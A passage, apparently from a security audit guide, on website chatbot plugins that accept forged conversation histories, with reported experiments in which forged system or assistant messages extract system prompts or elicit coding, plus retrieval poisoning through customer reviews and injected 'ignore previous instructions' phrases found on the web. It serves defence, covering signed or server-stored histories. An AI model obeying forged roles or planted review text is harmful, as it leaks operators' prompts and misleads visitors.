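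The averages hide big differences between models. GPT-4.1 revealed its system prompt in all 10 runs under either forged role, whichever prompt it had, and never when the user asked. With the weakest prompt, GPT-4.1-mini never revealed it after a forged system message, but did in four runs after a forged assistant message and in six after a user message. So a forged system message isn't always the most effective test. The averages are also much less certain than 50 runs might suggest, because they cover only five models, many of which scored 0 or 10.

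Hardened prompts helped most against coding, cutting the success of forged system messages from 9.8 to 6.2, and to 2.4 when the prompt banned coding by name. But an operator has to guess which misuse to ban. P1's developer later added a coding ban to its templates, which the researchers think was a response to real abuse. Hardening did nothing to stop forged messages from being used for extraction on the OpenAI models.

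Stricter system prompts did stop nearly every attack sent through the user role. Across all 11 models, the user message extracted the weakest prompt an average of 2.8 times out of 10, the hardened one never, and the one with the coding ban 0.1 times. For coding, the average fell from 1.0 to zero. This fits the order of authority, in which a system prompt outranks user messages but not other system messages.

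Testing only through the chat window can be misleading, as the results for the Gemini models show. With the weakest system prompt, a user message extracted the prompt 8.3 times out of 10. Hardening the prompt reduced that to zero, but the success of forged assistant messages rose from 6.0 to 9.7 out of 10. A tester who only typed attacks into the chat box would have approved a chatbot that revealed its prompt almost every time someone forged an assistant message by editing the request.

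Anthropic's models resisted these two tasks best. No user message worked on them, and forged assistant messages worked on only one model per task. For extraction, they worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the weakest prompt. For coding, they worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku unless the prompt banned coding.

All 11 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so an auditor cannot use the success rates to predict what a chatbot will do now. A repeat of the experiment with newer Claude models could also test the system role, which the original could not.

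The attacks were not especially strong either. For each task, the researchers wrote a draft, had ChatGPT turn it into five variants, and kept the one that worked best on some of the models. A determined attacker would try many more variants. In a smaller experiment with other wordings, forging the conversation history still raised success by up to about three times. Instructions that began by telling the model to ignore everything before them did worst, probably because providers train their models against that well-known trick.

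### Why a changed label has this effect

Kaya and colleagues blame a gap in the training. Models learn to refuse hostile instructions with the user label but see few or none with the system label, so changing that one token produces a request unlike those they learned to refuse. Machine learning researchers call this a distribution shift, meaning that the input differs from the training data in a way that makes the training unreliable.

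A simpler reading of the same results is that the training works as intended. The model has learned to obey system messages, so it obeys a forged message that is labelled as one. GPT-4.1's extraction results fit this reading well, with no successes for the user and 10 out of 10 for a forged system message. If the problem is a gap in the training data, providers could add examples of hostile system messages. But if the model is obeying correctly, more training of the same kind would make forged system messages more effective, and only the plugin can fix the problem. For system messages, the simpler reading seems more accurate, because a model cannot distinguish an operator's late change of instructions from a visitor's forgery.

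Neither reading explains forged assistant messages well. Assistant messages have no authority under OpenAI's rules, yet forged ones produced code in about half of the runs with the weakest prompt. Microsoft explains its own attack differently, saying that the model gives the reply that fits what looks like a genuine exchange. If the history shows the chatbot already offering to help with something, helping is the natural continuation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) similarly describes the assistant label as a sign to the model that the text is its own output and that it should trust and continue it.

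Work by Ye and colleagues from 2026 also suggests that the system label is weaker in some models than the one-token account implies. They trained classifiers to read from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each piece of text. They then put a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens into a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The classifier gave the message only about a 5% probability of being system text, while unlabelled text at the very start of the input scored close to 100%, so position counted for more than the label in this model. In 160 conflicts between a system and a user instruction, the classifier's reading also predicted moderately well which one the model would follow (an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

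In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) measured how 14 open-weight models handled conflicting instructions, using almost 1.9 million replies. They kept the text of the instructions the same and varied where it appeared, which role carried it, and whether a line of text named its source. In every Qwen model, a policy sent first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later instructions. In gpt-oss, it won most of them when the model acted at all. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy did worse in a real system message than in a user message with text calling it the operator's policy, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 14 models.

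These results do not contradict the 2025 experiments, which used commercial models with different training, but they make it unwise to assume that the system label works on every model. They also expose a weakness in the 2025 comparison, which gave the forged instructions their own message but put the user version in the same message as the question. Laddha and colleagues found that whether two conflicting instructions share a message can change which one the model follows, so a small part of the difference that Kaya's team measured may come from the message boundary and not from the role.

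This uncertainty has limited importance for an audit. A plugin that accepts the browser's history lets the visitor control the role, position and number of messages, so an attacker can use whichever of these the model responds to.

Once a plugin closes the flaw, the visitor can write only in the user role, and the model's training is more likely to keep it following the system prompt. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations with correctly labelled messages and found that, on average, they followed the system prompt in 84.6% of direct conflicts with a user. Results varied widely by model, with overall scores, which also covered instructions hidden in tool output, ranging from 32.9% to 97.8%. System prompts may still be hard to keep secret, since *Just Ask* (2026) reports extracting them from all 41 models it tested. An operator should therefore keep passwords,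 private data and anything else confidential out of the system prompt, even after the developer has fixed the plugin.

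## Protecting the conversation history

A plugin can stop visitors from forging the conversation history in three ways. It can store the history on its own server, have the model provider store it, or leave it in the browser with a signature that the server checks. Kaya and colleagues suggest all three. In a March 2025 post, Microsoft traces the problem to systems that trust a history supplied by the client. It recommends server storage and signatures, and wants model providers to do the signing. For a website chatbot, the plugin is better placed to sign the history, because the history includes a greeting that no model wrote.

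| Repair | What the browser sends | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plugin's server stores the history | The new question and a session cookie | A stranger opens or changes someone else's chat | Storing visitors' personal data |
| The model provider stores it | The same | The same, or the provider discontinues the feature | Dependence on one provider |
| The browser carries it, signed | The new question, the old messages and their tags | The visitor rewinds the chat, or the key leaks | Key management and larger requests |

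Server storage is probably the best choice for most plugins. The eight plugins that accepted forged histories already save chats for operators to read in a dashboard, so they could build the prompt from saved messages while collecting little or no extra data. None of the three repairs would have worked for P12 when the researchers tested it, because it had no server between the browser and OpenAI to check the request.

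### Storing the history on the server

When the server stores the conversation history, the browser sends the new question and a chat identifier. The server looks up the saved messages, adds the question under the user role, calls the model and saves the reply. It must ignore any roles or earlier messages in the browser's request. P1's developer chose this fix.

If the server opens a chat for anyone who sends the right identifier, an attacker can still use a stranger's history instead of forging one. AI Engine, a WordPress chatbot plugin, had this flaw until version 3.5.5. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12510* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the plugin did not check that a user owned the conversation whose identifier the browser sent. If a site had switched on the plugin's discussions feature, anyone with a subscriber account could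 read other users' private chats and take over their records. Subscriber is the lowest account level in WordPress, and many sites let anyone register as one.

WPBot had several flaws of this kind in the summer of 2026. The flaw that let strangers delete stored chats affected every version up to 8.5.6, according to Wordfence's *WPBot <= 8.5.6* (2026), and version 8.5.7 fixed it. Another flaw, which became public twelve days after the first, affected every version up to 8.5.9. Rapid7 (2026) describes how it let anyone have full transcripts emailed to an address of their choice, along with visitors' names, email addresses and phone numbers. Operators who had promptly installed 8.5.7 therefore had to update again, to 8.6.0.

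A plugin may check who owns a chat in one function but not in another. An auditor should list every function that takes a chat or user identifier, including those that continue, display, delete, export or email a chat, and try each one from a second browser that does not own the chat.

Most visitors to a shop have no account, so the server needs another way to tell which chat belongs to which visitor. When a chat starts, the server can generate a long random session token, store it in a cookie that scripts on the page cannot read, and record which chat belongs to that token. Every later request must include the cookie. Some developers rely instead on a chat identifier that is too long to guess. This can work only while the identifier stays secret, and identifiers tend to end up in web addresses, emails and server logs.

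Attackers may also reach the stored chats through other flaws. Wordfence lists ten more in WPBot, published between March and July 2026. One was an SQL injection that required no login. Another let anyone save a script through the plugin's "conversation" parameter. The script would run in the browser of whoever opened the affected page, who might well be the operator reading the chat log.

### Letting the model provider store the history

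Kaya and colleagues recommended OpenAI's Threads feature as a ready-made place to store the history, but OpenAI shut it down on August 26, 2026, along with the rest of the Assistants API. The replacement for Threads, Conversations, stores tool calls and their output as well as messages, according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*. Requests for a thread's messages no longer work, so a plugin that kept its only copy of the history there can't retrieve it. The guide also explains how to turn old assistants into reusable prompt objects, but warns that OpenAI is phasing those out too. A plugin developer who relies on a provider's storage should expect to rewrite that part of the code from time to time.

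A plugin using OpenAI can now send each question with either a conversation ID or the ID of the previous response. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, but it keeps conversations, including whatever visitors typed, until the plugin deletes them. Linking each question to the previous response doesn't make long chats cheaper, because OpenAI charges for all the earlier messages again on every turn.

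The plugin still has to check who owns a chat, because all of its requests reach OpenAI with the same API key, whichever visitor asked the question. The migration guide includes a sample chat application, written for the old interface, that sensibly keeps the thread identifiers on the server and looks them up by session. But it reads the session identifier from the body of the browser's request and never checks who sent the request. Developers often leave security checks out of sample code to keep it short, but a chatbot that used this sample unchanged would have much the same flaw as AI Engine.

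The sample does handle roles correctly, because it takes only text from the browser and sets the role to "user" itself. OpenAI's interface accepts a list of new messages with each request, so if a plugin let the browser fill in this list, a visitor could add a forged system message to an otherwise genuine history. Similarly, if the browser chooses the identifier for the previous-response option, a visitor can send an older one and continue the conversation from that point.

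Storing the history with the model provider is also awkward for a plugin like P2, which lets operators choose between models from several companies. The developer would have to write and maintain a separate version for each company.

### Letting the browser carry a signed history

A developer who does not want to store chats on the server can keep them in the browser, as long as the server can recognise its own messages when they come back. Kaya and colleagues suggest digital signatures based on a secret that only the server holds. A full digital signature lets outsiders verify a message without being able to sign one. Here the same server signs and verifies the messages, so a simpler tool, HMAC, is enough.

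HMAC computes a short tag from a piece of data and a secret key. The same data and key always produce the same tag. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid tag for new data, even after seeing many valid tags. With the common hash function SHA-256, each tag is 32 bytes long.

The server computes a tag for every message in the chat:

`t_i = HMAC(k, session, i, role_i, message_i, t_(i-1))`

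Here k is the secret key, session identifies the chat, i is the message's position, and t_(i-1) is the previous message's tag. The first message has no predecessor, so t_0 is a fixed starting value. Each tag depends on the one before it, which links the messages into a chain.

The server has to encode the tag's inputs so that two different sets never produce the same string. If it just joined them, session 12 at position 3 and session 1 at position 23 would both begin with "123", and a tag for one might pass for the other. Writing each field's length in front of it prevents this. The server should also compute the tag over the exact bytes it sends, because otherwise a genuine message would fail the check if the browser changed a line break or an accented character.

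The key must never appear in the page or in the plugin's published code. Anyone can download a free WordPress plugin and read its code, so a key written there would be public and the same on every site. The plugin should generate a random key when the operator installs it.

In the kettle shop's chat, the history before the question about induction hobs has three messages.

| Position | Role | Message | Inputs to the tag, besides the key |
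|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | assistant | The greeting | Session A, 1, assistant, the greeting, t0 |
| 2 | user | The question about steel kettles | Session A, 2, user, the question, t1 |
| 3 | assistant | The answer naming the 1.7-litre kettle | Session A, 3, assistant, the answer, t2 |

The browser sends back these messages with tags t1, t2 and t3, plus the new question, which has no tag yet. The server reads the session from the cookie and recomputes the chain from the first message. If any tag differs, it rejects the whole request. Otherwise it labels the new question as a user message at position 4, adds the system prompt and any retrieved text, and calls the model. It then computes tags for the question and the reply and sends them to the browser.

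A visitor who tampers with the three messages gets the following results.

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit message 3 so that it promises a refund | Rejected | The new text does not produce t3 |
| Insert a system message between 2 and 3 | Rejected | The visitor has no valid tag for a system message at position 3 |
| Relabel message 2 from user to system | Rejected | The server computed t2 with the role "user" |
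| Swap messages 2 and 3 | Rejected | Both positions and both preceding tags are wrong |
| Replace message 3 with an answer and its tag from session B | Rejected | The tag depends on session B and on that chat's earlier messages |
| Remove message 3 | Accepted | Messages 1 and 2 still match t1 and t2 |

The role has to be part of the tag. Otherwise, a visitor could type hostile instructions into the chat window, get a valid tag for them as an ordinary question, and send them back relabelled as a system message.

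The server must also recompute every tag itself. If it took t2 from the browser and used it to check only message 3, the visitor could rewrite message 2, leave t2 unchanged and still pass the check. Eurostar's chatbot failed in a similar way because its server properly validated only the most recent messages.

The last row of the table is a real gap. A shortened chat is still valid because the server once issued exactly those messages in that order. To close the gap, the server has to store the latest position and tag for each session and reject anything older. This takes much less storage than the conversation itself, but avoiding stored state was part of the appeal of signing. The server also has to handle ordinary failures. For example, if the connection drops before a reply arrives, the browser has an older tag than the server expects, and the chat locks up unless the server can resend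 the reply.

Rewinding is a small risk for most shops, since any visitor can start a new chat anyway. It mainly helps a patient attacker, who can ask the same question from the same point until the model gives a useful answer, then keep that answer and continue from there. The refusals disappear from the history, and every message left in it is authentic. A chatbot that can issue refunds or change bookings should probably store the latest turn to prevent rewinding, but one that only answers product questions doesn't need to.

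### Why encrypted reasoning is no substitute

Model providers now protect some of what they return, but the plugin may still need to protect the conversation history. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and providers return it in encrypted form for the developer to send back with the next request. OpenAI does this by default. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, also offers Claude, and its *Thinking encryption* describes a signature that verifies that Claude generated the reasoning.

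Anthropic has gone further by tying each block of reasoning to everything before it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the system prompt, tools or earlier messages have changed since Claude produced the block. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. The check is meant to stop other companies from training their models on Claude's reasoning, which a customer could otherwise extract by editing the messages before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print it.

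This check is close to the provider-side signing that Microsoft proposed, but it does not protect a website from its visitors. A visitor who edits the history can also delete the reasoning blocks, which AWS notes developers must send back only when the model uses tools with extended thinking. Even if the blocks remain, the check covers only what came before each one, so a forged message after the last block would go undetected. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also still accept assistant messages that their models never wrote.

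The new check could mislead an auditor, though. If a plugin passes the reasoning blocks to the browser along with the replies, a forged message placed before a reasoning block would produce an error, making it look as if the plugin had caught the forgery. The auditor should remove the reasoning blocks and send the forged history again.

### Detecting changes to a stored history

Tags are also useful when the server stores the conversation history, because an attacker might still alter a saved chat by writing to the database through an SQL injection or another plugin on the same site.

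Giovanny and colleagues tested this kind of check in scripted chats of 15 turns. At the fifth turn, their program replaced one of the model's earlier answers in the stored history, for example with the claim that 1 + 1 = 1. Before each request, the checker computed a SHA-256 digest, a fingerprint of the whole history, and compared it with the one saved after the previous turn. If they differed, the checker restored the last good copy. It detected all 126 alterations in chats with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 with GPT-5.4 Mini, and raised no false alarms in 600 chats with an unaltered history.

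Those figures show little more than that the code works. For practical purposes, a digest always changes when the data does, and the check doesn't involve the model, so testing a second model could not have produced a different result. The comparison with text filters is more useful. Four common defences against prompt injection, which examine the text instead of its digest, each caught only 10% of the altered histories and also flagged many harmless chats.

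Because the digest had no key, the attacker could replace it along with the history. The attacker did this in 20 further chats, and the checker missed all 20. A plain digest would also be useless for a history kept in the browser, since the visitor could compute a new one. An HMAC tag fixes this if the key is stored somewhere the attacker cannot read, such as a configuration file outside the database. Tags do not help against someone who has taken over the whole server, because that person can also read the key.

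How much the check changed the models' behaviour depended on the attack. When the program replaced an earlier answer with a falsehood, an unprotected Gemini accepted it in only 0.1% of turns and GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model, in 2.5%. With the check in place, the rates were almost unchanged, at 0.0% and 2.7%. Models can easily reject a falsehood such as 1 + 1 = 1, whoever seems to have stated it. The forged instructions in Kaya and colleagues' experiments had far larger effects. In another test, Giovanny and colleagues built 35 cases of tampering with an AI system's memory from another benchmark's published description. The digest check cut the share of successful attacks in these cases from 77% to 37%.

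Developers have little reason to avoid tags because of speed, since computing a digest takes microseconds. The team measured median delays of 11.6% with Gemini and 13.8% with GLM, or roughly half a second and three seconds per turn, having expected less than 5%. Most of that delay was probably variation in how quickly the model providers responded.

### What a valid tag does not show

A valid tag shows that the server issued a message in a particular role and at a particular point in the chat, but not that the message is true. A visitor can ask the chatbot to repeat a sentence promising a refund, and if it does, the server will sign the sentence as an assistant message. A few turns later, the visitor can refer back to the promise. With signing, the visitor must first get the model to produce the sentence, which is harder than editing a request, but the resulting history may look the same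 as a forged one.

A valid tag also doesn't show that a message is harmless. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tests an AI agent that manages files, with a program outside the model checking signatures and permissions. The program rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. But a party with a valid permission limited to certain files still got the agent to delete some of those files in 31 of 42 trials. Leong presents the 750 rejections as a test that fixed rules work correctly, and cautions that they do not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts. The 31 deletions are more relevant to a chatbot with tools, because they involved no forgery.

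A visitor can also write a single message that imitates a conversation history, with invented replies and role labels. The server correctly signs it as one user message, but the model may still treat parts of it as earlier turns. Giovanny and colleagues cite an experiment with AI agents in which fake role labels inside tool output raised an attack's success rate from about 5% to 32%. A plugin can reduce the risk by removing the special markers that models use to separate messages, but a visitor can still imitate a conversation in plain words.

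The hardest attacks to catch spread a falsehood over several messages. A user might mention to the kettle shop's chatbot that the returns policy changed in the spring, say in another message that a friend got a refund after 80 days, and then ask for a refund on a kettle bought 75 days ago. Each message is authentic, and none looks suspicious on its own.

Giovanny and colleagues ran 80 chats in which they split a false claim into three, six or ten pieces, and another 40 with forged chains of reasoning. Their system checked the digest and the source of retrieved text, and looked for phrases typical of hostile instructions. None of these checks flagged any of the 120 chats.

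The attack often failed even after passing the checks. Gemini went along with the false claim in 19.5% of turns when it was split into three pieces, 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. GLM did so in 17.7% of turns with six pieces, and the forged reasoning never worked on either model. The exact percentages are uncertain because each condition had only 20 chats, a single AI model judged most of the answers, and the team strengthened the attacks partway through the study. The checks still clearly failed, because they examine one piece at a time and the falsehood appears only when the pieces are combined.

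### Whether signed edits would satisfy P2

P2's developer explained to Kaya and colleagues why the flaw had not been closed, writing that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages" and describing the issue as a delicate balance. P2 has by far the most sites among the plugins that still had the flaw in April 2025, so it matters whether a signed history could accommodate such edits. That depends on who makes them and where.

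The site's own server code can still change old messages, for example to remove phone numbers or replace a long chat with a summary. The server holds the key, so after editing a message it can compute new tags for that message and every later one. WordPress's built-in hooks let one piece of server code modify another's data, and many of the workflows P2's developer had in mind may already run on the server.

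Visitors also have good reasons to change the history, such as correcting a question or asking for a different answer. The server can allow this by returning to an earlier point in the conversation. If the visitor changes "steel" to "glass" in message 2, the server checks message 1, discards messages 2 and 3, accepts the new wording as a user message and asks the model for a new answer. This lets visitors edit their own messages without letting them alter the chatbot's. If the server also stores the latest turn, it has to record the new branch as the current one.

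In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar design, intended instead to make AI conversations reliable as legal evidence. They point out that a single chain of records cannot represent edited questions, regenerated answers or deletions. In their system, an edit starts a new branch and leaves the old one intact, and both the user and the server sign a summary of all the user's conversations. In their prototype, the cryptography took at most a few milliseconds per operation and added 0.9% to the storage for 21 kilobytes of text. A shop's chatbot hardly needs signatures from both sides, but the branches would let an operator see what a visitor changed.

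Changes made by a script in the browser are difficult to handle. For example, a site's script might add the contents of the shopping basket to the history before each question. The server cannot distinguish this from a forgery, because the script and the visitor use the same browser. Giving the script a signing key would also give the key to the visitor. The developer has to either move the job to the server, which can look up the basket itself, or send the basket as ordinary visitor text under the user role. Any workflow that depends on the browser rewriting system or assistant messages would have to change, whatever signature scheme the server uses.

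Anthropic faced the same objection when it tied reasoning to earlier messages, since many developers had legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, such as summarising old turns to save space, inserting reminders, or changing the available tools partway through. Anthropic now advises developers in the feature's documentation only to add to a conversation. It offers dedicated functions for the most common edits, including summarising old turns and adding or removing tools. P2 could similarly replace free editing with a short list of permitted changes that its server carries out.

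Until then, a simpler option is for P2 to reject forged messages by default and let sites that depend on browser edits turn this protection off. P2 already logs a warning when it detects forged messages.

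## Finding out which scraped text reaches the chatbot

Protecting the conversation history doesn't protect the rest of the prompt. A visitor who can't forge a message can still post a review, and if the plugin's scraper collects it, it may be included in the prompt when somebody else asks a question. An auditor therefore has to find out whether text by customers and other outsiders gets into the chatbot's answers, which is hard because most plugins don't show what they retrieved.

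### One review in two chunks

Suppose the page for the kettle contains 900 tokens of visible text, in this order.

| Tokens | Text | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | Description and specifications, ending with the suitable hobs (gas and electric) | The shop |
| 401–460 | A review that reports that the kettle works fine on induction | A customer |
| 461–700 | Four more reviews | Other customers |
| 701–900 | Delivery and returns terms | The shop |

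In a browser, readers can easily tell the shop's text from customers' reviews because the page's HTML puts each review in its own container, usually with a name, a date and a star rating. The scraper removes the HTML and joins all the text together. The plugin then splits the result into pieces called chunks.

With the settings from Kaya and colleagues' simulation (600 tokens per chunk, 300 of overlap), a new chunk starts every 300 tokens. The first chunk covers tokens 1 to 600, and the second covers 301 to 900. Both contain the whole induction review. In the first chunk, it follows the shop's full description. In the second, it and the other reviews come between the last 100 tokens of the specifications and the shop's returns terms.

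Because the chunks overlap, most short reviews end up whole in two of them. Except near the ends of a page, every token belongs to two chunks, and a 60-token review fits whole into both from 241 of every 300 possible starting positions, or about 80% of the time. Otherwise, one chunk holds all of it and the chunks on either side each hold part. Any review of up to 300 tokens stays whole in at least one chunk. Developers use overlap to keep passages intact, and it preserves a customer's text just as well as the shop's.

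Other common settings also combine text by different authors in one chunk. According to *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), Microsoft recommends 512-token chunks with 25% overlap for Azure AI Search, and Google's RAG Engine defaults to 1,024-token chunks with 256 tokens of overlap. At Google's setting, the whole kettle page would fit in one chunk.

When a visitor asks whether the kettle works on an induction hob, the software compares the question's embedding with a single embedding for each chunk. That embedding covers the whole chunk, so the search can't retrieve the shop's sentences without the customer's. Both chunks are about this kettle and mention hobs, so if the plugin retrieves several chunks per question, as many do, the model may well get the review twice.

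The model then receives the statements that the kettle suits gas and electric hobs and that it works fine on induction. It may not be able to identify the second statement as a customer's. The heading "Customer reviews" and the reviewer's name are visible text, so the scraper probably kept them. But on a page with 40 reviews, most chunks begin long after the heading, and chunking can separate a review from its author's name. A reviewer can also type a line that looks like one of the shop's headings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the same problem in retrieval systems generally and calls for research on how to preserve provenance through the embedding step.

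### What the plugins collect and what operators can see

Kaya and colleagues tested the 17 plugins' scrapers on pages that included third-party content, and 15 consistently picked it up. The exceptions were P14, which uses scraped text only for fine-tuning, and P15. Markers for those two appeared on only 36 of the 17,474 sites in the April 2025 list, so nearly every site on it used a plugin that can collect reviews. Whether a particular chatbot's scraper collects them depends on whether the operator switched it on and which pages it visits. Outsiders' text can also get onto a site through social media feeds, guest blog posts, community wikis and support threads.

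Of the 15 plugins, only P7 and P11 show the retrieved text in their dashboards. Operators of P2, P8, P9, P10 and P12 can find it in the model provider's logs. The other eight offer neither option. Their markers appeared on about 11,200 sites in April 2025. If one of those chatbots gives a strange answer, its operator can read the question and the answer but not the retrieved text that led to the answer.

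An auditor can get around this with a harmless test on the private copy of the site:

1. Post a review that contains an invented detail found nowhere else, such as a kettle lid in a colour called "brindle teal".
2. Run the scraper and ask the chatbot about the lid, naming the product so that the search has something to match.
3. If the chatbot mentions the colour, reviews reach the model. If it doesn't, reword the question a few times, because the search may have picked a different chunk.
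4. Delete the review and ask again, both immediately and after the next scrape.

On the live site, the operator can search the knowledge base for reviewers' names if the plugin gives access to it. Most plugins that use RAG store the knowledge base with an outside service, usually Pinecone or OpenAI. The search should also cover personal information, because Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that revealed email addresses and past customer service conversations, and none of the plugins had a built-in filter for such material.

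### Why planted text keeps working

A forged history affects only the forger's own chat, but the search returns a planted review to anyone whose question matches it. Looking for suspicious messages in the chat log won't help detect this attack, because the attacker never has to contact the chatbot and the affected visitors have done nothing unusual.

Deleting the planted review from the page may not remove it from the chatbot. The copy in the knowledge base stays until the plugin scrapes the page again, and it may stay longer if the new scrape adds text without removing the old version. Frequent scraping therefore adds a planted review to the chatbot sooner but also removes it sooner. With P2's option to copy the page a visitor is viewing, a review can reach the model as soon as the shop displays it.

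### A check of 100 shops

To see whether this already happens on live sites, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops with a working P1 chatbot. They planted no content on these sites. If a shop displayed reviews, they asked its chatbot about them, for example why a named customer had complained about a certain product.

| Step | Shops |
|---|---|
| Shop has a working P1 chatbot | 100 |
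| Shop accepts reviews or comments | 41 |
| Shop displays them on product pages | 36 |
| Chatbot repeats specific details from them | 13 |

With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the 13% runs from about 8% to 21%. The 36% share among the 36 shops that display reviews is more relevant to an operator whose shop also displays them, but it is less certain, with an interval from about 22% to 52%.

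The true share of exposed chatbots is probably higher than 13%. The researchers asked each chatbot no more than five questions, and several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers but may still have had access to the reviews. A chatbot's search may also have missed the relevant chunk of text. The researchers looked only for reviews and comments on product pages, so a chatbot that had ingested only guest blog posts or support threads would have counted as unexposed.

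Some of the other 23 chatbots may really have had no reviews in their scraped text, though. Their operators may have scraped only the help pages, or a script may have added the reviews after the page loaded, so a simple scraper would have missed them.

The result is also hard to apply to other plugins. P1's customers may set up the scraper differently from P2's, and P2's option to copy the current page could expose far more reviews than a scheduled scrape. Shops make up about a tenth of the sites on the August 2024 list, or roughly 1,100. Even if 13% of them were exposed and all their chatbots worked, about 140 shops would be affected, far fewer than the roughly 8,000 sites with markers of plugins that accepted forged histories. The total for all kinds of site could be much larger, but nobody has checked the forums, clinics and universities.

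The check also measured exposure, not successful attacks. A shop may read reviews before publishing them or accept them only from buyers, and the model may ignore instructions in a review that gets through.

### From PoisonedRAG to more realistic tests

In knowledge-base poisoning, an attacker plants text for a retrieval system to find. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first such attack on RAG systems. It added five texts per target question to a database of millions of texts and got the answer the attacker wanted 90% of the time. According to *TRIS* (2026), one part of each text made the search retrieve it, in the simplest version by repeating the question, and the other part steered the answer. The planted text could simply state a falsehood as fact, without giving the model instructions.

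*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later introduced *CorruptRAG*, an attack that needs only one planted text per question. But these early results came from favourable conditions, and several teams have since tested the attacks under more realistic ones.

One difference is that a real knowledge base may state the correct answer many times. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks on standard sets of questions, then repeated them after adding more correct text to the databases. Most attacks became far weaker. They were also less effective in multi-turn conversations, which is how people use a website chatbot. However, repetition gives a small shop little protection. The shop may describe each kettle on only one page and never mention induction, so a customer's sentence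 about induction would be the only text on the subject. Planted falsehoods should therefore work best on subjects that the shop's own pages don't cover.

The search also has to retrieve the planted text. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted one hostile text per question in 11 document collections. On its own, the text never appeared among the top five results. Adding a prefix of five to ten tokens, optimised by a program to match the question, put it there nearly every time in seven of the collections. The optimisation cost as little as 21 cents per question.

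On a product page, a reviewer may not need such a prefix. The review shares a chunk with the shop's own description, so a question that matches the description also retrieves the review. In Kaya and colleagues' simulated shop, the planted review reached the model in a chunk with harmless text, but it also opened with the product's name to help the search, so the simulation can't show how much the shared chunk alone helped. The optimised prefix might even work badly in a review, because the reviewer doesn't know where a chunk will start. Chang and colleagues found that a prefix made for the start of a text nearly stopped working with OpenAI's embeddings when they moved it 20 tokens in.

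Chunking can weaken an attack by cutting the planted text in two. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why older attacks do much worse in practical systems. Another is that visitors don't phrase questions the way the attacker expected, and even slight rewording could halve an attack's success. Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write planted text that still works when it is split or the question is reworded. This text changed factual answers up to 1.68 times as effectively as earlier attacks. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* found that chunking made no difference to its attack. Short reviews are also hard to split, as the kettle example shows.

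*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to online shopping and uses product data from Amazon. The attacker edits one product's text so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. Earlier studies gave the edited text straight to the model. Yin and colleagues first put it through a search and then a reranker, a model that reorders the search results and passes on the best five. Of the seven attacks they tried, a fixed text telling the model to abandon its task did badly. It made the product's entry less similar to the shopper's question, so the search dropped the entry about 40% of the time. The best attack used a language model to write a persuasive text that repeated the question, and it did slightly better with the search than without.

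| Test | Attack | Success in the easier setting | Success in the more realistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: more correct text in the database | *PoisonedRAG*, without access to the search model | 62% | 11% |
| The same | *CorruptRAG*, stronger variant | 88% | 50% |
| Yin and colleagues: search and reranker included | Fixed override text | 44% | 15% |
| The same | Best text written by a language model | 50% | 54% |
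| *Poisoning the Neighborhood*: documents cut into chunks | Its own attack | 41% | 41% |

Crude attacks mostly fail in realistic settings, but attacks designed for those settings still work about half the time. These percentages are not estimates for a shop's chatbot. Yin and colleagues tested only one small model, Qwen3-8B, which they chose partly because it is easy to attack. Their attacker also controlled a product's entire entry, whereas a reviewer controls only a few sentences below it. But the attacker in *Confundo* could not query the target system at all, whereas anyone can chat with a shop's chatbot to check whether a planted review is working.

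### Injected instructions already on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for instructions to AI systems that people have already put on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 typical phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, then reviewed the matches to remove harmless ones. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages. Another 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, bringing the total to 15,387.

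| Who put the instruction on the page (Common Crawl only) | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% |
| Outside contributors, for example in job postings and marketplace listings | 2,124 | 17.6% |
| Users, in comments and similar posts | 220 | 1.8% |

The 220 instructions from users were on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million. Most pages in the archive have no comments, so the rate among pages with reviews must be higher, but planted comments of this kind still seem to be rare. A site that publishes other sellers' listings should count those as third-party content too, which raises the share from outsiders to 19%.

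Few of the instructions seem to be aimed at a shop's chatbot. More than half of the full set are meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense such as random numbers. Thousands more are meant to stop companies from reusing a site's content or to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 are meant to manipulate reputations, including 502 that call for positive reviews, which is probably closest to what a dishonest seller would want from a chatbot.

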